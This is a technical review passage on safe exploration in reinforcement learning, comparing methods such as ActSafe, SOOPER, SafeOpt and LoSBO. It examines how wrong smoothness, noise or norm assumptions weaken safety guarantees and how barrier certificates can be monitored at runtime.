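In simulation, ActSafe explored a pendulum for ten episodes using a Gaussian process model and never exceeded the limit on rotation speed. A version that used the model's best guess instead of the worst case did exceed the limit, as did OPAX, an exploration algorithm without safety constraints. However, ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

For tasks with camera images, an ensemble of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process, and the disagreement between the networks measures uncertainty. Networks with random initial weights cannot predict what is dangerous, so the system first collected data without safety constraints for 200,000 steps, or 4% of the five million training steps. It then began safe exploration, with the average cost of a 1,000-step episode capped at 25.

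ActSafe exceeded the cap much less than the other methods, though one of them earned a slightly higher reward. As and colleagues also tested three versions of these tasks in which the robot got little or no reward until it was close to success. ActSafe clearly outperformed a variant that pursued only the reward, and it exceeded the cap only once. This supports the view that a system sometimes has to look for informative data deliberately, because the task alone doesn't lead it to that data.

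In one experiment, however, having fewer strategies to choose from made exploration faster. A cart had to swing up a pole while staying near the centre of its track. ActSafe learned enough to solve the task after a million exploration steps, while OPAX, which could go anywhere, needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe reached the rewarding states sooner because it had a smaller region to explore. This matches Carr and colleagues' finding that restrictions can speed up learning when the useful states lie inside the permitted region.

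When even the earliest data collection must be safe, a simulator can provide the first data. For example, As and colleagues trained a robot for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment, then changed the strength of its motors and the damping of the floor. Without pessimism about the model, the robot did not always stay safe after the change. They also used ActSafe to steer a simulated humanoid through a field of poles using camera images, with far fewer safety violations than OPAX. The humanoid already had a working controller for walking, so ActSafe only had to learn where to go.

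### SOOPER: start from a cautious strategy

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a complete strategy, called the prior strategy, that is safe but not very good. It can come from a simulator or recorded data. Its expected cost must stay below the cap under every model that is plausible at the start, and its cost from every state must be no higher than the best safe strategy's. The theory assumes smooth dynamics and Gaussian noise, as ActSafe's does.

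In each episode, SOOPER works as follows:

1. The current strategy proposes an action.
2. SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and following the prior strategy from then on.
3. If the sum is below d, the system performs the action. Otherwise, the prior strategy chooses the action.
4. After the episode, SOOPER updates its model with the new data.
5. It then trains a new strategy inside the model, with a bonus for visiting states and actions about which the model is uncertain.

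Suppose the cap is 10 and the system has incurred a cost of 4. If the pessimistic estimate for the proposed action is 7, the sum is 11 and the prior strategy takes over. Later, a more accurate model might lower the estimate to 5. The sum is then 9, so the system can take the same action. The set of permitted behaviours grows without anyone computing it.

In step 5, a simulated run ends as soon as the prior strategy would have to take over. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior strategy would still earn. If the estimate is 20, the learner has a reason to look for a safe route that earns more than 20. Ending runs this way turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard learning algorithms can solve.

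ActSafe explores before it optimises for reward, so it can perform poorly until exploration ends. SOOPER does both at once, and Wendl and colleagues bound its cumulative regret, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe strategy. The bound grows with √N times the 3.5th power of a measure of how much there is to learn. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks to zero if this measure grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N.

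### A problem with the safety rule

Wendl and colleagues state that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the cap in every episode. Its rule ensures this when the dynamics are deterministic and the error bounds hold, but when outcomes are random, the rule can fail even if the model is perfect.

Suppose the cap is 0.5, the prior strategy incurs no cost, and a risky action has a 40% chance of incurring a cost of 1. SOOPER permits the action, because the cost so far is 0 and the expected cost is 0.4. If the action incurs no cost, SOOPER permits it again for the same reason. The expected total cost is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, which exceeds the cap. Discounting later costs slightly makes little difference. The δ-shield has a similar weakness, since it also evaluates each action as if the system would take no more risks afterwards.

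The designer could fix this by subtracting each action's expected extra cost from the budget, even when the actual cost turns out to be lower. The first attempt would then use 0.4, and SOOPER would block the second.

The rule can also be too strict. In the earlier example with s₁ and s₂, a strategy that takes the risky action only in s₁ fails half the time. This is safe on average under a cap of 0.6, but SOOPER would block the action because the expected cost from s₁ is 1. The regret bound compares SOOPER with the best strategy that is safe on average, which SOOPER might never be able to use in a case like this.

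Setting the cap to zero does not make it a hard constraint either. The sum in step 2 is never negative, so it could never be below zero, and the system would follow the prior strategy forever. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints that must hold in particular states with high probability to future work.

### What SOOPER achieved

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They first trained prior strategies in simulators whose dynamics differed from those of the test environment, then continued training in the test environment. SOOPER kept its average cost within the cap throughout training in all five tasks. It also improved on the prior strategy at least as much as any other method that stayed within the cap. In a further test, it learned to swing up a pole from small greyscale images, using an image-processing network trained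 beforehand.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a strategy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward while keeping the cost within the cap, averaged over five training runs. In a second test, the starting strategy came from 25,000 recorded steps of the real car, and SOOPER again improved on it within the cap. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre gently and still stay within the cap.

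Other experiments tested why the method works. SOOPER used the prior strategy less and less during training, as one would expect if the set of permitted behaviour is growing. When the simulated runs did not end early, the learner had no reason to avoid actions that triggered the prior strategy, and costs stayed high. With a small bonus for uncertainty, the system explored too little to enlarge the set, and with a large one it gave up too much reward.

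The quality of the fallback can matter as well as the size of the safe set. In one task, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal a robot had to find. SOOPER fell back on a strategy trained for the larger goal, while a comparison method braked. Both methods started learning from the same strategy and stayed safe, but the braking robot learned more slowly. A fallback trained for the task keeps the robot moving towards useful places instead of stopping it.

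### Why implicit sets scale further

SafeOpt and similar methods keep track of every setting they might try. With ten possible values for each parameter, a controller with three parameters has 1,000 settings, and one with ten parameters has ten billion. According to As and colleagues, this has limited such methods to simple controllers with few parameters. Their own strategy for the image tasks has 750,000 parameters. Methods that compute safe states on a grid have the same problem as the number of state variables grows.

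An implicit set avoids this because the algorithm only has to test the strategies it considers using. It simulates a strategy in the learned model, estimates the worst-case cost, and adjusts the parameters to improve the result. The total computation depends on how much each simulation requires and how many adjustments are made, not on the number of possible strategies. However, nobody knows how large the set is, and the search can overlook a good strategy inside it.

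SOOPER's safety check, like a filter based on an explicit set, does not depend on the reward, so a designer could reuse it for other tasks.

The formal guarantees have not scaled as far as the algorithms. Both ActSafe and SOOPER allow for model error by adding a penalty to the cost, proportional to the model's uncertainty. SOOPER's theorem gives a formula for this penalty. For a system with four state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, costs of at most 1 per step and error bounds of two standard deviations, the formula multiplies the uncertainty by 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 would add nearly 6 to the cost of every step, so almost nothing would pass the check.

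In practice, researchers choose a more convenient penalty by experiment. As and colleagues say they treat it as an adjustable setting, and Wendl and colleagues found that a smaller penalty led to higher reward while a larger one kept costs within the cap more reliably. Disagreement between neural networks also measures uncertainty only approximately, without the proven error bounds of a Gaussian process. The theorems therefore do not cover the results for humanoids and camera images, which are experimental evidence of safety.

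### The families compared

The table compares these methods with those that compute a safe set explicitly. The guarantees in the third column hold only under each method's assumptions. The last column gives the most demanding example described here for each family of methods.

| Family | Required at the start | Guarantee during learning | How the allowed behaviour grows | Largest problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
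| Explicit safe sets | a safe starting point or a rough model, and limits on how fast things change | every action is safe with high probability | new data certify more states, settings or actions | simulated drone with ten state variables |
| Constrained Markov decision processes | a cost for unsafe behaviour and a cap | none with standard algorithms | nothing is blocked, and the cap only influences learning | simulated humanoid |
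| Recovery RL | records that include violations | none | the critic revises its risk estimates | physical surgical robot with camera images |
| MASE | an emergency stop that works in every state, and error bounds on the cost | every run stays within its limits with high probability | smaller error bounds let more actions pass | simulated car among hazards |
| ActSafe | one safe strategy in theory, and unsafe data or a simulator for the image tasks | expected cost stays within the cap with high probability | more strategies pass as the worst-case cost falls | simulated humanoid with camera images and a ready-made walking controller |
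| SOOPER | a cautious strategy that is safe under every plausible model | expected cost stays within the cap if outcomes are not random | the prior strategy takes over less often | physical race car and simulated humanoid |

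## What happens when the assumptions behind a guarantee fail

When a designer adds an action to a safe set, the certificate has to be right about that action too. The actions added last are usually furthest from the data, so they depend most on assumptions about how the machine behaves where nobody has measured it. The main objection to keeping the set as large as possible is that a wrong assumption that does no harm in a small, well-tested set can make a large one dangerous.

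Yang and colleagues note that almost all safe exploration methods assume some kind of continuity, usually as a numerical limit on how irregular the unknown function can be. Most guarantees also assume that the designer knows how large measurement errors can get and that the dynamics stay the same.

### How a wrong constant spreads

The safety proof in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) works by induction. As in SafeOpt, each newly certified state relies on an earlier one. Every step uses the same Lipschitz constant L, so if L is too small, any state certified after the start may be unsafe.

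Suppose a dial has settings one unit apart, and scores of 0 or more are safe. The true score is 3.0 at setting 0 and falls by 1.5 with each setting after that, so setting 2 is the last safe one. If the designer assumes the score changes by at most 1 per unit (L = 1), an exact measurement of setting 0 certifies everything within 3 units. This includes setting 3, whose true score is −1.5.

If the system measures setting 1 next, it finds a score of 1.5. A drop of 1.5 over one unit proves that L = 1 is wrong, but SafeOpt does not check for such contradictions, so setting 3 stays in the safe set. A check would help only if the steep part began inside the measured region. If the scores were 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 and then fell to −1.0, all the measurements from the safe settings would be consistent with L = 1.

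### Why data cannot confirm the limit

Real machines can change just as abruptly at the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives the example of a system that multiplies its state by a constant *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, the state has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 if *a* = 0.9999 and grown by about the same factor if *a* = 1.0001. A learner that tries only safe values of *a* never observes this growth, so its data can make the system look much smoother than it is.

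Gaussian process methods usually restrict a function's irregularity by assuming an upper limit on its norm, a number that tends to be larger for functions that vary more or faster. The number of standard deviations in the confidence interval, β, is this limit plus a term for noise, so a limit that is too low can make the intervals too narrow everywhere.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain why a finite dataset generally gives only an underestimate. Among all functions that pass through noise-free data, one has the smallest norm. The true function also passes through the data, so its norm is at least as large, but the data do not determine how much larger. The distance between the two functions at any point is at most

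P·√(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²),

where ‖f‖ is the true norm, ‖s‖ is the smallest norm that fits, and P depends on the kernel and the measurement points. If ‖f‖ is 10 and ‖s‖ is 2, this limit is 9.8P. A designer who assumes a norm of 2.5 would calculate 1.5P, less than a sixth of that.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with certificates that only have to hold for random samples. Finitely many samples cannot rule out violations elsewhere, so the guarantees that allow no violations add a Lipschitz assumption.

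The limit therefore has to come from prior knowledge. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to derive a numerical limit from realistic engineering knowledge. A Lipschitz constant is easier to judge because it limits how fast performance changes as the settings change. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving it from physics or accurate simulations, and leaves users to judge each case. Estimating it from experiments doesn't work when safety is strict, because those experiments would already have to be safe.

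### Violations in safe Bayesian optimization

SafeOpt belongs to a family of methods called safe Bayesian optimization. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of replaced the proven value of β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

The first test used β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, with 10,000 datasets for each function. On average, a function left its confidence interval at one or more points in 2,727 of its 10,000 datasets, but this number varied widely between functions. The data came from only a quarter of the range checked, which makes the test hard but realistic, since a safe learner also has data from only part of the range.

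They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The versions with an assumed norm used the proven formula for β and should have violated the constraint in at most 1% of runs. The last column shows their own method, LoSBO. In the table, 0% performance corresponds to the safety limit and 100% to the function's maximum.

| | β = 2 | Assumed norm 2.5 | True norm 10 | Assumed norm 20 | LoSBO |
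|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with violations, average | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with violations, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never started exploring | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

When the assumed norm was a quarter of the true one, the violation rate averaged across functions was still below 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and the worst function's rate was over 13 times the limit. An engineer tuning one machine cannot know in advance whether its function is closer to the average or the worst.

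Overestimating the norm is safe but limits exploration. Even with the correct norm, 30% of runs never started exploring, and doubling it raised this to 68%. An overestimated Lipschitz constant can also stop the safe set from growing. A designer who underestimates the norm gets better performance and, on most machines, may see no violations, so ordinary experience can encourage designers to guess too low.

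*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* reports the same pattern on simulated robots. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when the assumed norm was small, for instance by crashing a lunar lander, and mostly explored little or stopped early when it was large. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also cites violations caused by other wrong Gaussian process settings, and adds that it is not always clear how to choose these settings for a truly unknown function.

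Wrong assumptions about noise can also make the safe set too large. If L is 1, a reading that is 1 too high can extend the certified distance by a whole unit. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) point out in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* that most methods assume equally strong noise everywhere and very few extreme errors, which may not be true of radar, lidar or network delays. Their method draws samples from the noise distribution and uses the largest as the noise limit. With 459 samples, a designer can be 99% confident that at most 1% of noise values exceed it. They used the method to tune a controller for a simulated robot arm. The method still requires a known norm and a noise distribution that the designer can sample from.

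### A learner that finds the errors

The risk from a wrong certificate also depends on how the system chooses its actions. Suppose 100 actions are certified at every step, but one of them causes a failure. A system that chooses uniformly at random has a 1% chance of failing at each step. A learner that is w times as likely to pick the bad action as each of the others has a w/(w + 99) chance.

| How likely the learner is to pick the bad action | Failure per step | Failure within 10 steps |
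|---|---|---|
| a tenth as likely as each other action | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| equally likely | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 10 times as likely | 9.2% | 61.8% |
| 100 times as likely | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| always picks it | 100% | 100% |

The certificate is correct for 99% of the actions in every row, so this percentage alone is almost useless for predicting how often the machine will fail.

A learner that seeks reward may well favour the bad action, because reward often rises towards the safety limit. In the FAITH experiments, the strategy trained with the bold filter left the permitted range in every run and earned a higher return by doing so. If failures carry a penalty, a learner will eventually avoid such actions, but only after it has failed. A learner can also tend to avoid the bad action, as in the first row, if the errors lie where the task gives it no reason to go.

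Learners that seek information have a similar problem, because methods like SafeOpt take many of their measurements at the edge of the certified region. The violation rates above therefore come from a system that does not choose its measurements at random.

The size of the safe set matters more when the guarantee can fail. If each certified action has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, a set of 100 actions has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one error, and a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A system that chooses uniformly has an expected failure rate of 0.1% per step with either set, but the larger set is much more dangerous with a learner that finds and exploits any error. Real errors are not independent, since one wrong constant can produce many of them, but the difference between the two kinds of learner remains.

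A guarantee that covers all certified actions at once protects against this. If there is a 99% probability that all certified actions are safe, no preference among them can raise the failure probability above 1%. The proofs for SafeOpt and similar methods give such a guarantee, whereas the 95% interval in the drone experiment of Fisac and colleagues applied to each state separately. But the stronger guarantee also fails if the assumed norm is wrong. Preferences can then lead to errors that random actions would rarely find, which is why tests with random actions reveal less than adversarial tests like those of Mazouz and colleagues.

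People can make the same mistake when constructing a certificate. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) question earlier work that took a bound for a barrier function fixed in advance and applied it to one chosen using the data. An optimiser that searches many barrier functions may find one that fits the samples by luck, so the bound has to hold for all the candidates at once.

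### Safety without trusting the Gaussian process

Planning for the worst case a model allows does not guarantee safety if the model's uncertainty estimates are wrong. The safety theorem of Wendl and colleagues assumes a well-calibrated model. If their penalty is 10 times the model's estimated uncertainty and that estimate is 0.01, the penalty is 0.1, even if the prediction is off by 1.

LoSBO, the method in the last column of the first table, avoids this by using the Gaussian process only to choose among safe settings. It certifies a setting at distance d from a measured one if

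y − E − L·d ≥ h,

where y is the reading, E is a limit on the noise and h is the safety limit. With y = 2.0, E = 0.3, L = 1 and h = 0, it certifies everything within 1.7 units. If L and E are valid, every setting it tries is safe with certainty, however wrong the Gaussian process is. Designers can therefore adjust β freely to improve exploration.

LoSBO had no violations in a million runs and performed better than SafeOpt did with the true norm. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions and added 10%, which nobody can do for a machine whose true functions are unknown. The experiments support the claim that LoSBO stays safe when its Gaussian process is wrong, but they don't test what happens when L is wrong. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it sometimes won't.

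If the noise can reach 0.3, a safe setting with a true score of 0.1 can produce a reading of −0.2 and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. According to the paper, doubling E prevents these false alarms but makes the safe set smaller.

### Estimating the missing limit

Some methods estimate the norm by making further assumptions. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, sorts them by norm and uses a value near the top as the limit. It never lowers this limit afterwards. In a test with 200 known functions, the estimate was too low for two of them (1%), while the guarantee allows 10%. The method also tuned a real pendulum controller for 30 rounds without a violation.

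The guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The paper states that this assumption is a prior belief about the function. If a machine's true function is much less smooth than the random functions, its norm could still be above the limit.

Wenzel and colleagues instead track how the smallest norm that fits the data grows as the measurement points get closer together. Suppose the squared norm rises from 60 to 80 to 90 as the spacing is halved twice. The second increase is half the first, so the squared norm should approach 100 and the norm should approach 10. This method works only if the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It also needs exact measurements that are safe to take anywhere, so it is useful for approximating a controller that a computer can evaluate, but not for exploring an unknown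 machine.

A third approach needs neither a norm nor a Lipschitz constant. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) sample many whole functions that fit the data and use the lowest and highest values at each setting as the bounds. The sampled functions can include sudden jumps, which Gaussian processes handle badly. The bounds cover all settings at once, so a learner's preference for some settings does not weaken them, but the number of samples needed grows with the number of settings. By the paper's basic formula, 100 settings and two unknown functions require about 4,500 samples for the bounds to hold with 90% probability, at 99% confidence.

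In 20 rounds on a real pendulum, the method improved the controller considerably and caused no violations. Its guarantee also assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the samples. If the designer's samples include no jumps but the machine's true function has one, the bounds can fail.

Where a few violations are tolerable, the system can use them to correct its confidence. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method that shrinks the safe set whenever the violation rate exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, for example, eight violations in 100 trials would shrink the set. The method doesn't need a correct norm, but it can detect that the safe set is too large only by violating the constraint.

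### Guarantees from disturbance samples

For some machines, the dynamics are well known and the main uncertainty comes from the wind or the road surface. Wu, Wagner and colleagues assume the dynamics are known and use independent samples of the disturbance, without knowing its distribution or a Lipschitz constant. They look for a barrier function that keeps the system in a safe region for every sampled disturbance, then bound the probability that a new disturbance breaks this condition.

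If that probability is at most ε, the system stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. For 99% safety over 100 steps, ε has to be about 1 in 10,000. Confirming an ε this small with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 samples without a violation, even for a single barrier fixed in advance, and choosing the barrier from the data takes more samples.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) extend the approach to unlimited time in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. They also assume that the designer knows a bounded set containing all possible disturbances, and that disturbances near every point of this set can occur. They prove that, under these assumptions, the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever only if there is a region that no possible disturbance can push it out of. The designer finds such a region without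 samples, and uses samples only to certify that the system will probably reach it safely.

Both papers illustrate their methods with numerical examples. The methods certify a system whose controller is already fixed, so certifying a set of permitted actions would require a condition that covers every action in it. The samples must also come from the conditions the machine will face, so samples from calm days do not support a guarantee for storms.

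### Monitoring a certificate during operation

A certificate can also be correct when the machine starts work and become wrong later, as parts wear out or the surroundings change. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this while the machine is running. The certificate requires that the expected value of the barrier, which is at least 1 outside the safe region, never rises, so the monitor checks for evidence of a rise.

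The monitor starts each run with a score of 1. After each step, it multiplies the score by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the barrier and λ is a non-negative weight, chosen before the step and small enough that the score can't become negative. If the certificate is valid, the expected score never rises, and the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm set at a score of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of being triggered falsely in each run, however often someone checks the score.

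Suppose λ is 5. If the barrier rises by 0.02 at every step, the score grows by 10% per step and passes 20 after 32 steps. If the barrier alternately rises and falls by 0.02, each pair of steps multiplies the score by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so random variation does not build up into an alarm.

The alarm may still come too late. If the barrier starts at 0.1, it is at 0.74 when the alarm sounds, and the system is still inside the safe region. If it starts at 0.4, it reaches 1 after 30 steps, and the system may already have left the safe region by the time the alarm sounds. With the same λ, a sudden jump from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the score by only 5.5. Cao and colleagues say explicitly that their monitor detects a failing certificate and does not predict danger.

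The method doesn't require a model of the dynamics or a known noise distribution, but it needs accurate observations of the state and a predefined response to the alarm. The response also has to work under the changed dynamics, and a fallback certified with the old model might not. In a test with a learned robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions as input, combining the monitors with a predefined response reduced the number of unsafe runs. Evaluating the barriers and running the monitors took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average.

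A monitor of this kind could also supervise a learner with a large set of permitted actions, if the barrier condition is supposed to hold for each one. A learner that keeps returning to actions where the condition fails would quickly produce evidence against the certificate, making the error easier to detect. This helps only if the evidence builds up over many small steps before the first serious failure.
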